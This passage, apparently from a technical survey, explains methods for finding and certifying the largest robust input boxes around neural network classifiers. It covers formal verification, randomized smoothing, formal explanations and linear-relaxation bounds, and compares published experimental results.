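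Another approach optimises the box against a sample of points and then verifies it. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande et al., 2026) does this for systems controlled by a neural network. The method looks for a box of states from which the system is certain to move into a target set. It simulates the system from many sampled states, then uses a small mixed-integer linear program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) to find the largest box that contains none of the sampled states that missed the target. A separate check tests whether every state in the box reaches the target, and the method refines the box if the check fails.

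The same idea gives an upper limit on the size of a robust box. A robust box contains no adversarial examples, so the largest box that avoids the sampled ones is at least as large as the optimal robust box. In the first example, suppose that the only known adversarial example is (0.6, 0.6). A box avoids it if one of its upper bounds is below 0.6, so its total width can be anything below 3.6, whereas the true optimum is 3. Each further adversarial example can lower this limit, while the size of any box that a verifier has proved robust is a lower limit on the optimum. If the largest box that avoids the samples is robust, it is optimal. With hundreds of features, however, the number of adversarial examples needed to find such a box could be enormous.

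Lawless and colleagues find the largest box exactly, but for linear classifiers and a property called confinement. They study decisions such as loans, where applicants can change some of their features but not others. A box is confined if no one in it can obtain the desired outcome through any permitted change. If changing nothing is permitted, every point of a confined box has the unfavourable class, so the box is also robust. A robust box may not be confined, because someone in it may be able to leave it and get the loan. Lawless and colleagues search for the largest confined box anywhere in a chosen region, so it need not contain a particular person.

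The method relies on Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply them by suitable non-negative weights and add them up to get a contradiction. In the first example, suppose that an adversarial input must satisfy x_1 + x_2 ≥ 1.01. Every point in the box satisfies x_1 ≤ u_1 and x_2 ≤ u_2, and therefore x_1 + x_2 ≤ u_1 + u_2. If u_1 + u_2 is at most 1, this contradicts the first inequality, so the box contains no adversarial input. Here, we get the contradiction by adding the three inequalities with equal weights.

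A solver can therefore search for the bounds and the weights at the same time. It maximises the sum of the normalised widths and accepts a box only with weights that prove it confined. Because the weights multiply the bounds, the constraints contain products of two unknowns, and the task becomes a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, which is often harder to solve than a linear one. Lawless and colleagues rescale continuous features to the desired precision, then restrict the bounds to whole numbers to prevent rounding problems, so the result is optimal at that precision.

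On three datasets with 21 to 43 features, the program took less than 5 seconds on average. It was also applied to a risk score for criminal sentencing in Pennsylvania, where it found two groups, defined by age and gender, that could never receive a low-risk rating. However, a single optimal box may describe only a small part of the problem. Repeating the search while excluding the boxes already found yielded at least 100 confined boxes in each of the three datasets.

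Farkas' lemma applies only to continuous variables. If some variables are integers, the program may need a separate set of weights for every combination of their values, although Lawless and colleagues prove that one set is enough under many common constraints. A ReLU network is linear only for a fixed set of active ReLUs, so a direct extension could need separate weights for every activation pattern. Lawless and colleagues expect that many models beyond linear ones, such as combinations of decision trees, would lead to programs too large to solve.

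### Measuring regions with probabilistic guarantees

Randomized smoothing certifies regions without analysing the network's layers. It adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If one class is frequent enough, this smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change within a certain distance of the input. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network itself. It is also probabilistic, because the frequencies are estimated from a sample. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) uses 100,000 noisy copies per input and a confidence level of 99.9%.

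The usual method adds equally strong noise to every feature and certifies a region that extends equally far in each. Anisotropic smoothing gives each feature i its own noise level σ_i. If distance is the largest change in any feature, the certified region is a box with half-widths σ_i × R, where R depends on how often the most frequent class occurs. The box is symmetric in the sense used here, although the paper's title uses the word "asymmetric". For Euclidean distance, the region is an ellipsoid.

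Hong and colleagues measure such a region in two ways. The certified radius is the smallest of the box's half-widths, σ_i R, which is also that of the largest uniform ball inside the box. The Alternative Lebesgue Measure (ALM) is the geometric mean of the half-widths. If R is 1 and the noise levels are 0.5 and 2, the certified radius is 0.5 and the ALM is 1. With both noise levels at 1 and the same R, both measures are 1. The two boxes have equal volumes, but the first guarantees robustness to only half as large a change in the most sensitive feature. Hong and colleagues therefore treat the ALM as an auxiliary measure, not a formal guarantee.

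The ALM is the same quantity as the "proxy radius" that Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) introduced earlier in *ANCER*. They call one certificate superior to another only if its region strictly contains the other's, and they use volume to measure size. The same distinction separates maximal from optimal boxes. A measure of size ranks every pair of regions, including the many that containment leaves unranked.

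The choice of measure also affects comparisons between smoothing methods. Hong and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a method classifies correctly and certifies to at least a given size. On the ImageNet photographs at a size of 1.5, with Euclidean distance, their method reaches 58% by ALM, matching the figure they list for ANCER, but only 53% by certified radius. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images at a size of 2.25, it reaches 57% by ALM and 65% by certified radius. These two CIFAR-10 figures must come from different regions, because the ALM is never smaller than the certified radius. The method has a separate training objective for each measure, which would explain the difference.

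Enlarging a region in this way also differs from enlarging a box around an input to a fixed network, because changing the noise levels changes the smoothed classifier. The most effective version of the method chooses the noise levels separately for each input, so two certified regions may apply to different smoothed classifiers even if the underlying network is the same.

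## Expanding a box one bound at a time

For a fixed network, a simple search always ends at a maximal box if a complete verifier answers all its queries. The search starts with the box that contains only the input, so l_i = u_i = x_i for every feature. It then moves one of the 2d bounds outward as far as the verifier can prove the box robust, leaves it there, and repeats this once for each remaining bound.

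While only one bound moves, each larger box contains the smaller ones, so binary search works as it does for uniform balls. The first query puts the bound at the edge of the domain. If the verifier proves that box robust, the bound stays there. Otherwise, the verifier returns an adversarial example. The example's other features are all within their current ranges, so the bound has to stop before the example's value in the moving feature. The next query puts the bound between the input and that value. The search stops when the gap between the last safe position and the nearest known unsafe one is at most a chosen step t. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* uses adversarial examples in the same way for uniform balls, where the example's distance from the input becomes the new upper limit on the radius.

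### Why one pass is enough

Each bound has to be expanded only once. Suppose the upper bound of feature i stopped at u_i because raising it to u_i + t would add an adversarial example a to the box. Then a_i lies between u_i and u_i + t, and every other coordinate of a lies within the box's bounds at that point. Bounds only move outward, so those coordinates also lie within the final box's bounds. Raising u_i by t would therefore still add a to the box.

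The same argument applies to every bound that stopped before the edge of the domain, so the final box passes the one-bound test for maximality with step t. For 8-bit pixels, t can be one pixel value, and the box is then exactly maximal.

The proof also holds for a pass that starts from any other robust box, such as the largest uniform ball, and the resulting maximal box contains the starting one. The proof requires an adversarial example for every bound that stopped early, so it fails if a bound stopped only because the verifier timed out.

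### How the order decides the result

In the previous section's example with the slanted boundary 10x_1 + x_2 = 1, if the search raises the first feature's upper bound before the second's, it ends at [−1, 0.1] × [−1, 0], with a total width of 2.1. In the opposite order, it ends at [−1, 0] × [−1, 1], with a total width of 3.

Moving one bound of a feature never limits how far the opposite bound can move, because the slab of new points beyond a bound depends on the ranges of the other features, not on the opposite bound. If the search handles the two bounds of each feature together, only the order of the features matters, but 784 features can still be ordered in about 10^1930 ways.

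For a linear classifier with two classes, expanding the bounds in order from the least to the most sensitive feature gives the box with the largest total width. In a ReLU network, the sensitivity to a feature varies across the input space, so a ranking calculated at the input may be wrong farther from it.

The search cannot reach some maximal boxes, whatever order it expands the bounds in. With the boundary x_1 + x_2 = 1, a pass from the input can only end at [−1, 1] × [−1, 0] or [−1, 0] × [−1, 1], each with an area of 2. The maximal square [−1, 0.5] × [−1, 0.5] has an area of 2.25, but the search cannot find it because it moves the first upper bound as far as possible before moving the other.

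### Counting the queries

A greyscale image of 784 pixels has 1,568 bounds. Each pixel has 256 possible values, so binary search needs up to 8 queries per bound, which makes

2 × 784 × 8 = 12,544 queries.

At one second per query, a single image takes about 3.5 hours, whereas 8 queries are enough to find the largest uniform ball. Moving each bound by one pixel value at a time would take up to about 200,000 queries, or 55 hours. Some images need fewer queries, because a bound that starts at the edge of the domain needs none and a bound that can reach the edge needs only one.

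### Abductive and inflated explanations

Researchers who study formal explanations use the same procedure to explain individual decisions. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. It describes a robust box with zero width in the chosen features and full range in all the others.

The standard way to find one is to fix every feature, then try freeing them one at a time. A feature stays free if the verifier proves that the class cannot change, and otherwise returns to its fixed value. This takes one query per feature, and one pass is enough for the same reason as before.

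The resulting box is usually not maximal, because the fixed features may also have some room to move. An inflated explanation widens each of their values to a maximal range and leaves the other features free. The algorithm of Izza and colleagues takes an abductive explanation and goes through its features in some order. For each numerical feature, it first tests whether the upper limit can move to the edge of the domain without allowing the class to change. If not, it raises the limit by a fixed step until the class can change, then takes back the last step. It treats the lower limit in the same way. For a feature with unordered values, such as the colour of a car, it tries to add one value at a time, which gives a set instead of an interval. The inflated explanation is therefore a maximal box, up to the step size.

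In the grading example, the student's marks earn a B. The quiz mark has to stay fixed at this stage, because freeing it could raise the weighted sum to 9.5, which is an A. The exam and homework marks can both be freed, because the weighted sum then reaches at most 8.5 and the project mark of 8 alone secures the B. The project mark has to stay fixed, because a 10 would earn an A. Eight steps of 0.2 then raise the upper limit of the quiz mark from 5 to 6.6. A ninth step fails because a quiz mark of 6.8 could lead to a weighted sum of 9.04.

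Small steps make this slow, so Izza and colleagues suggest using a coarse step followed by a fine one, or binary search if the range is finite. They tested the method on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, not on neural networks. Across 38 datasets with 4 to 64 features, computing an inflated explanation took 7.11 seconds on average. On the slowest dataset, it took 144.48 seconds, compared with 0.80 seconds for a plain abductive explanation.

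Starting from an abductive explanation can change the final box. With the boundary 10x_1 + x_2 = 1, the only abductive explanation is the first feature, because x_2 can take any value if x_1 stays at 0. Widening x_1 then always leads to the box of total width 3, so the search avoids the smaller box of total width 2.1. Izza and colleagues suggest that the search could also start with all the features fixed and widen each in turn, and that the features left without their full range would form an abductive explanation. The smaller box is a counterexample, because neither feature has its full range but fixing the first one is enough.

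The order still matters when there are several abductive explanations. In the previous section's example with 784 features, the order determines whether the total width is 1 or 783.

### One optimisation per bound

Rocha Filho and colleagues avoid fixed steps by computing the nearest unsafe value directly, as described earlier. For the upper bound of feature i, their method Onestep looks for the smallest value of x′_i that meets three conditions:

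- x′_i is at least x_i;
- every other feature is within its current range;
- the point x′ has a different class from the input.

Features outside the abductive explanation are free throughout.

For a linear support vector machine, this is a linear program, which can be solved quickly. For a ReLU network, the program needs a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU to record whether it is active. Solving this program once replaces a series of verifier queries, but it may be harder to solve than any single query. Rocha Filho and colleagues did not time Onestep against the fixed-step method.

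Onestep still widens the first feature's range as far as it can. In one of their examples, a linear classifier assigns an iris flower to the species setosa. The flower's sepals are 3.4 cm wide, and its petals are 1.4 cm long and 0.3 cm wide. Onestep lets the sepal width range from 2.51 to 4.40 cm, but neither petal measurement can then increase.

Their second method, Twostep, makes two passes. In the first, each bound moves only a fraction p of the distance it could go. The second pass starts from this smaller box and moves every bound as far as possible, so the result is again maximal up to the tolerance. For the iris, Twostep narrows the sepal width range to 2.84–4.40 cm, which allows petals up to 1.73 cm long and 0.38 cm wide. The box now contains 13 flowers from the dataset instead of 8.

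The boundary x_1 + x_2 = 1 shows why this helps. Suppose p = 0.5 and both features start fixed. In the first pass, the first upper bound could reach 1 but stops at 0.5, and the second could then reach 0.5 but stops at 0.25. In the second pass, the first moves to 0.75 and the second has to stay at 0.25. The resulting box has an area of 2.19, compared with 2 for a single pass and 2.25 for the best possible box.

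Rocha Filho and colleagues compared the methods on 12 datasets with 4 to 34 features, all scaled to run from 0 to 1. They trained a linear support vector machine and a small neural network on each. The networks had one hidden layer with as many ReLUs as there were features. These are some of the averages for the networks, with Onestep on the left of each arrow and Twostep with p = 0.25 on the right:

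| Dataset | Features | Seconds | Range width | Data points in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 2.09 → 2.12 | 19.57 → 21.81 |
| Banknote | 4 | 0.16 → 0.20 | 2.31 → 2.33 | 25.15 → 33.34 |
| Glass | 9 | 0.34 → 0.52 | 3.68 → 3.72 | 1.46 → 2.52 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 1.94 → 4.02 | 14.36 → 14.93 | 1.01 → 1.01 |

The paper describes the range width as a mean over the features, but the figures exceed 1, which a mean could not do here, so they are presumably total widths. If so, the average diameter for Ionosphere is 0.42 with Onestep and 0.44 with Twostep. These boxes still rarely contain any data point other than the input itself, because a point is outside the box if even one feature is out of range, which becomes more likely with more features.

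Total width is also a poor guide to which box covers more data. For the linear classifier on Iris, Twostep with p = 0.5 reduced the total width from 2.55 to 2.52 but raised the average number of flowers in the box from 30.41 to 35.56. Twostep avoids very narrow ranges, which exclude the most data.

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) also criticises interval methods for favouring the features they widen first. In its experiments, these methods could not always widen every feature's interval. The paper instead computes logical formulas, which can describe regions with shapes other than boxes. Its fastest variant needs only one call to a logical solver, but the formulas are more complicated than a list of intervals.

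### What complete verifiers can handle

The networks in these experiments have at most 34 hidden units. The 2026 verification competition gives a better idea of what verifiers can do with larger networks. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. This verifier calculates bounds on the network's outputs and, where they are too loose, splits the problem into cases and repeats the calculation for each. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

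The results vary a lot between benchmarks. For α,β-CROWN, they include:

| Benchmark | Networks | Average time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs, 5 inputs | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 186 of 186 |
| CORA | 7 layers of 250 ReLUs, 784 or 3,072 inputs | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17 or 19 convolutional layers, 3,072 inputs | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 160 of 200 |
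| Certified training | Convolutional image classifiers | 360 s | 27 | 11 | 38 of 60 |

These rates are probably lower than for ordinary queries. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that a basic incomplete method can verify, and 60% of the certified-training tasks had taken α,β-CROWN more than 100 seconds in an earlier trial. But a search for a maximal box also produces hard queries. As each binary search approaches the decision boundary, the smallest margin in the box approaches 0. To prove such a box robust, the verifier needs bounds with an error smaller than that margin, which usually requires splitting into many more cases.

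Even a low timeout rate matters over a whole pass. If 1% of the 12,544 queries for an image hit a 100-second limit, the roughly 125 timeouts would add about 3.5 hours, and the final box would no longer be proven maximal.

An incomplete verifier would avoid long waits but miss many proofs. SuperSimple, a baseline tool in the competition, searches for adversarial examples and then tries to prove the property without splitting into cases. It proved 54 properties on ACAS Xu, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. The gap was much smaller on the CORA networks, where SuperSimple proved 21 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 25.

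Explanation methods involve the same choice. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up the queries by merging hidden units into a smaller network that covers the behaviour of the original. A set of features that fixes the smaller network's prediction also fixes the original's. However, a set that is minimal for the smaller network may contain features that are unnecessary for the original, so the method gradually refines the smaller network. *FAME* (2026) uses approximate output bounds and can free a whole batch of features with one certificate. Its explanations are also correct but not necessarily minimal. For boxes, both shortcuts can stop a bound before it has expanded as far as it could.

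### Reusing work between queries

The thousands of queries in a pass concern the same network and similar boxes, so a verifier could save time by reusing earlier results. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* does this for verifiers that split on whether a ReLU is active or inactive. When the verifier proves that a combination of ReLU states cannot contain a counterexample, it stores the combination as a conflict. In later queries, it can skip any combination that includes a stored conflict.

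A conflict for one box also holds for every smaller box inside it, because a combination with no counterexample in the larger box has none in the smaller one. It may not hold for a larger box, which contains points that the proof did not cover. A search that expands its box therefore cannot safely reuse conflicts from earlier boxes.

Conflicts can still help within the binary search for a single bound. If the verifier fails to prove a large box robust, the conflicts it found apply to the smaller boxes it tries next. When the search moves to another feature, it makes that feature's range wider than in any earlier query. The new box therefore doesn't lie inside any earlier one, and the stored conflicts no longer apply.

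The paper measured the benefit on three tasks:

- **Largest uniform ball.** On a classifier of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The number of inputs solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.
- **Splitting a box into smaller ones.** In tests on networks for spacecraft docking, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, or by a factor of 1.92. This task benefits most because every new box lies inside the one before it.
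- **Minimal sets of fixed features.** On a classifier of traffic signs, the average set shrank only from 848.52 to 844.21 features in the same time. These averages cover the 70 of 1,000 images for which there were any conflicts to reuse.

Of the three, the search for fixed features is the most similar to expanding a box one bound at a time, and it gained the least. A speed-up of 1.35 times would only reduce the time for an image from 3.5 hours to 2.6. The times for uniform balls also suggest that one second per query is optimistic. The faster version took almost four minutes on average to find a single half-width, and an asymmetric box for the same network has 1,568 bounds. If each bound took as long as that half-width, one box would take more than four days.

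## Gradient search with linear bounds and why its boxes stop short

A gradient search saves time by moving all the bounds of a box at once. It needs a formula that takes these bounds and returns a guaranteed lower limit on the margin inside the box. The formula's gradient shows how quickly this limit falls as each bound moves outward. Some incomplete verifiers provide such a formula, which lets a search find a box for a small image classifier in a few seconds. But the formula usually underestimates the margin, so the search often stops while the box could still grow.

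### Replacing a ReLU with two lines

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound a network's scores. It starts from the range of each input feature and works forward through the layers. To find an upper bound u on a unit's z, it sets every input with a positive weight to its upper limit and every input with a negative weight to its lower limit. The opposite choice gives the lower bound l. The unit's output then lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). This method is fast, but it treats each unit's inputs as if they could vary independently, although they all depend on the same features.

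Linear relaxation keeps track of that dependence. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns z everywhere in the box, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0. Otherwise the ReLU is undecided, and the verifier encloses it between two lines:

α × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l), for l ≤ z ≤ u.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues choose α = u / (u − l), which makes the two lines parallel.

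The verifier then works backward from the margin and replaces each undecided ReLU with one of its lines. For a lower limit on the margin, it uses the lower line where the ReLU's output has a positive coefficient and the upper line where the coefficient is negative. At the input layer, this leaves a linear function that never exceeds the margin inside the box:

m(x′) ≥ a_1 x′_1 + … + a_d x′_d + b.

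A linear function reaches its minimum over a box at a corner, so the verifier can compute that minimum directly. If it is positive, the box is robust.

Each step of this calculation is an explicit formula in the bounds of the box. Moving a side outward changes the values l and u of the hidden units, which changes the slopes of the lines and therefore the limit on the margin. Back-propagation, the algorithm that calculates gradients when a network is trained, can therefore calculate how fast the limit falls as each side moves. The formula has kinks, for example where a ReLU becomes undecided, but a search can use the slope on one side.

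### A network with two neurons

A network with one input feature and two ReLUs shows how much these methods can miss. Let x run from −4 to 4, let the given input be 0, and let the margin be

m(x) = 5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 4).

The second ReLU is active throughout the domain. The margin is 1 − x if x is negative and 1 otherwise. It is therefore at least 1 everywhere, so the domain contains no decision boundary and the only maximal box is the domain itself.

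On the box [−r, r], interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0 for ReLU(x) and an upper bound of 4 + r for ReLU(x + 4), so the margin is at least 1 − r. The true margin is never that low, because ReLU(x) is 0 only if x is at most 0, while ReLU(x + 4) reaches 4 + r only if x = r.

With parallel lines, the undecided ReLU has l = −r and u = r, so both lines have a slope of 1/2 and ReLU(x) is at least x/2. The margin is then at least

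5 + x/2 − (x + 4) = 1 − x/2,

which is smallest at x = r. An exact analysis splits the box at x = 0 and finds a margin of at least 1 in both halves.

| Method | Lower limit on the margin in [−r, r] | Proves the box robust if |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 − r | r < 1 |
| Parallel lines | 1 − r/2 | r < 2 |
| Exact analysis | 1 | r ≤ 4 |

A search that uses parallel lines therefore stops just short of [−2, 2], which is half the domain. The box is robust but not maximal, since no adversarial examples prevent it from growing. The slope is also misleading, because it implies that each unit of r reduces the margin by 0.5, whereas the true smallest margin stays at 1.

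The error increases with the size of the box. The vertical gap between the parallel lines is −ul / (u − l), which is r/2 here. In a larger network, a wider box also leaves more ReLUs undecided. Loose bounds are therefore a greater problem when searching for large boxes than when checking small ones.

### Maximising the volume of a symmetric box

The method of Liu and colleagues looks for the symmetric box with the largest volume that its bounds can prove robust. It goes through five steps:

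1. **Set the objective.** The method maximises the sum of the logarithms of the half-widths ε_1, …, ε_d.
2. **Bound the scores.** For the current box, it calculates a lower limit L_c on the score of the given input's class c and an upper limit U_j on the score of every other class j.
3. **Set the constraint.** It requires L_c − U_j to be at least δ for every other class, where δ is a small positive number.
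4. **Optimise.** It adjusts all the half-widths by gradient descent and penalises any violation of the constraint.
5. **Shrink.** If the final box still violates the constraint, it multiplies every half-width by 0.99 and repeats this until the constraint holds.

The fourth step uses the augmented Lagrangian method. Write v_j = L_c − U_j − δ, which is negative if class j violates the constraint. The program minimises

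−(log ε_1 + … + log ε_d) + the sum over j of [λ_j (v_j − y_j) + (ρ/2)(v_j − y_j)²].

Here y_j is a nonnegative auxiliary variable whose best value is max(0, v_j + λ_j/ρ). If a class has always met its constraint, y_j equals v_j and the penalty is zero. If a class violates its constraint, y_j is 0 at first and the penalty grows with the square of the violation. After each round, the program adds ρ(v_j − y_j) to λ_j, which increases the penalty for classes that still violate their constraints. Without these multipliers, ρ would have to grow towards infinity to enforce the constraints, which causes numerical trouble.

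To keep the descent stable, the program also writes each half-width as a square so that it cannot become negative, and it limits the length of the gradient, which can otherwise become very large when a half-width is small.

The last step is necessary because a penalty only discourages violations. Suppose the program applies the limit 1 − r/2 to the two-neuron network with δ = 0.01, so the constraint requires r to be at most 1.98. If the descent ends at r = 2.1, six reductions bring r down to about 1.977, and the program proves the box robust.

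Shrinking moves every side of the box inward, including those that did not contribute to the violation. The program does not test whether some of them could move back out, so the final box may not be maximal even among the boxes that its linear bounds can verify.

The second step also loses information because it bounds each score separately. Suppose the two-neuron network gives class c the score 5 + ReLU(x) and the other class the score ReLU(x + 4). The best separate bounds are a lower bound of 5 for class c and an upper bound of 4 + r for the other class. Their difference is 1 − r, so the method could only prove boxes with r below 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. To get 1 − r/2, it would have to apply the linear relaxation to the difference between the scores.

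For the limits themselves, Liu and colleagues use both interval arithmetic and parallel lines, because neither is always better. They illustrate this with two small networks that have two inputs, equal at first, each of which can move by ε. With all weights set to 1 or −1, the results are:

| Output | True range | Interval arithmetic | Parallel lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x_1 − x_2) | 0 to 2ε | 0 to 2ε | −ε to 2ε |
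| ReLU(x_1 − x_2) + ReLU(x_2 − x_1) | 0 to 2ε | 0 to 4ε | 0 to 2ε |

Interval arithmetic is exact for the single ReLU, which the lines only approximate. For the sum, it does not account for the fact that the two ReLUs have opposite inputs and so cannot both be large. The program therefore calculates the limits for every unit with both methods and keeps the tighter ones. Parallel lines tend to do better in networks with wide layers, while interval arithmetic tends to do better in very large boxes.

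### How much larger the symmetric boxes are

Liu and colleagues tested fully connected networks with three hidden layers on three sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and colour photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They trained each network twice, once normally and once adversarially. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data, in this case with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The table gives the average half-width of the uniform balls and the average geometric mean of the half-widths of the symmetric boxes, with pixel values from −1 to 1:

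| Images | Training | Uniform ball | Symmetric box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three networks | Normal | 0.030–0.032 | 0.035–0.036 | 1.13–1.18 |
| MNIST, three networks | Adversarial | 0.044–0.069 | 0.117–0.168 | 2.43–2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Normal | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN | Normal | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

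Giving each pixel its own half-width added only 5% to 18% for the normally trained MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, but much more for the adversarially trained ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger gain to pixels that these networks largely ignore, whose intervals the search can widen without using up much of the margin. For one MNIST image, some pixels reached a half-width of 0.4, compared with 0.057 for the uniform ball.

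SVHN has the highest ratios but the smallest boxes. On this scale, neighbouring 8-bit pixel values are about 0.0078 apart. The average uniform ball for the normally trained network is too small to contain any valid image besides the original, and even the symmetric box has a typical half-width smaller than this spacing.

The figures also depend on how tight the bounds are. For the adversarially trained MNIST networks, the symmetric boxes shrink from 0.168 to 0.140 to 0.117 as the layers grow from 100 to 300 to 500 units. The larger networks may be less robust, but the bounds also become looser as layers get wider, and these results don't show how much each effect contributes.

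### Separate widths to the left and right

Amoeba, a program by Li and colleagues, searches for the largest-volume asymmetric box in much the same way, using an augmented Lagrangian and a final round of shrinking. It handles convolutional layers directly, whereas Liu and colleagues treat them as fully connected layers with mostly zero weights.

The two-neuron network shows why separate widths help. For a box [−a, b], interval arithmetic gives a margin of at least 1 − b, whatever a is. The lower end of the box can therefore move to −4 and the upper end to just below 1. This box is almost 5 wide, compared with less than 2 for a symmetric box using interval arithmetic and less than 4 for a symmetric box using parallel lines.

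Parallel lines give a slightly larger box. The margin on the box [−a, b] is then at least 1 − ab / (a + b), so if the lower end is at −4, the upper end can approach 4/3. The largest box that can be proved robust this way is just under 5.33 wide, well short of the domain's width of 8.

On 2,000 images per dataset, Amoeba found larger boxes than the uniform and symmetric methods for every network. The earlier ratios come from a normally trained Fashion-MNIST network, where Amoeba's boxes were 1.41 times as wide as the uniform balls and 1.33 times as wide as the symmetric boxes. The symmetric boxes were therefore only about 1.06 times as wide as the uniform balls, close to the 1.05 that Liu and colleagues found for a larger network. Most of the gain on this network thus came from letting each pixel's range extend by different amounts below and above its original value, rather than from giving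 each pixel its own width.

We would expect this if the decision boundary is nearly flat around the input, because each pixel then has a safe direction, but a symmetric box can extend no further in that direction than in the opposite one.

The extra freedom cost little time. These are the average times in seconds for four of the normally trained networks:

| Network | Uniform | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
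|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.23 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| MNIST, fully connected (MNIST500) | 1.85 | 2.47 | 2.76 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected (FMNIST100) | 1.23 | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| SVHN, fully connected (SVHN300) | 2.63 | 4.01 | 4.79 |

The formulas that Li and colleagues give for bounding the scores are plain interval arithmetic, which is often much looser than linear relaxation. Amoeba's boxes could therefore probably grow with tighter bounds.

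The optimisation problem also leaves out the limits of the pixel range. A black pixel already has the lowest valid value, so extending its interval below that value adds volume to the box but no valid images. Part of the measured gain may therefore lie outside the valid input domain.

Li and colleagues also used the boxes to guide attacks. They reasoned that the pixels with the narrowest intervals are the most vulnerable, so they restricted existing attacks to those pixels. One attack, C&W, looks for the smallest change that fools the network. On a convolutional MNIST network, it fooled the network on every image, with or without guidance:

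| Attack | Pixels changed | Total change | Euclidean distance | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 415 | 28.8 | 2.22 | 0.58 |
| Guided by symmetric boxes | 73 | 22.7 | 2.79 | 0.87 |
| Guided by asymmetric boxes | 57 | 19.5 | 3.04 | 1.11 |

The guided attacks changed far fewer pixels but changed each one by more. Li and colleagues describe these attacks as stronger because the total change is smaller, but they are weaker when measured by Euclidean distance. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the guidance often made no difference.

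### Do boxes have the same shape for every input?

If boxes had nearly the same proportions for every image, a search could start from the shape of an earlier box. The proportions would also show which pixels matter to the network in general. Liu and colleagues concluded that the proportions are largely the same across images, while Li and colleagues disagree.

Liu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the half-widths for every pair of test images. This similarity is 1 if one list of half-widths is a multiple of the other, and about 0.75 on average for two lists of 784 random numbers between 0 and 1. For the MNIST network with 300 units per layer, the mean was 0.977 and the minimum 0.50 after normal training. After adversarial training, the mean was 0.996 and the minimum 0.91. Adversarial training increased the mean for every network except the one for Fashion-MNIST.

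Li and colleagues also found high cosine similarities, but they argue that cosine similarity is the wrong measure because the widest intervals dominate it, while the important pixels have narrow intervals. For example, the widths (1, 1, 0.01) and (1, 1, 0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.998, although the third interval is ten times as wide in the second box.

They prefer the Wasserstein distance, which treats each list of widths as a distribution and measures the least effort needed to turn one into the other. A smaller distance means more similar boxes. These are some of their averages over pairs of 200 images:

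| Network | Training | Cosine similarity | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Normal | 0.983 | 0.045 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Adversarial | 0.997 | 0.026 |
| MNIST, convolutional | Normal | 0.930 | 0.034 |
| MNIST, convolutional | Adversarial | 0.923 | 0.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | Normal | 0.778 | 0.021 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | Adversarial | 0.873 | 0.118 |

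The boxes of the adversarially trained convolutional MNIST network differed by more than 0.045, the average distance between MNIST images of different digits.

The two measures can contradict each other. Of the 16 networks that Li and colleagues tested, the normally trained convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST had the least similar boxes by cosine similarity and the most similar boxes by Wasserstein distance.

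Liu and colleagues tested only fully connected networks, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. By both measures, adversarial training makes the boxes more alike for the fully connected networks trained on MNIST and SVHN. Li and colleagues' pictures are consistent with this. In their adversarially trained fully connected networks, the narrow intervals form an ellipse for every MNIST image and the outline of a coat for every Fashion-MNIST image, even an image of a boot. In the convolutional networks, the narrow intervals instead follow the outline of the particular digit or item of clothing.

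Li and colleagues also compared the right width minus the left width, which shows which direction gives each pixel more room. By this measure, adversarial training made the boxes less alike in seven of the eight pairs of networks. Two images can therefore have similar total widths at each pixel but have more room in opposite directions.

Some of the similarity may also come from the bounds rather than the networks. In a symmetric box, the value z of a first-layer unit can move up or down by the sum of |w_i| × ε_i, where w_i is the weight of pixel i. This amount is the same for every image. A pixel with large weights therefore widens the ranges of many units, even for images where those units hardly affect the class. We would need a method with exact bounds to find out how similar the true maximal boxes are.

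### How linear bounds have improved

Newer verifiers address several of the weaknesses that limit these boxes. One method, α-CROWN, tunes the slope α of the lower line separately for each undecided ReLU. In the two-neuron network, a lower line with slope α proves a margin of at least 1 − (1 − α) × r. A slope of 0 does no better than interval arithmetic, but a slope of 1 proves a margin of at least 1 for every box. Gradient ascent finds this slope because the bound rises with α, so tuning α is enough to prove the whole domain robust.

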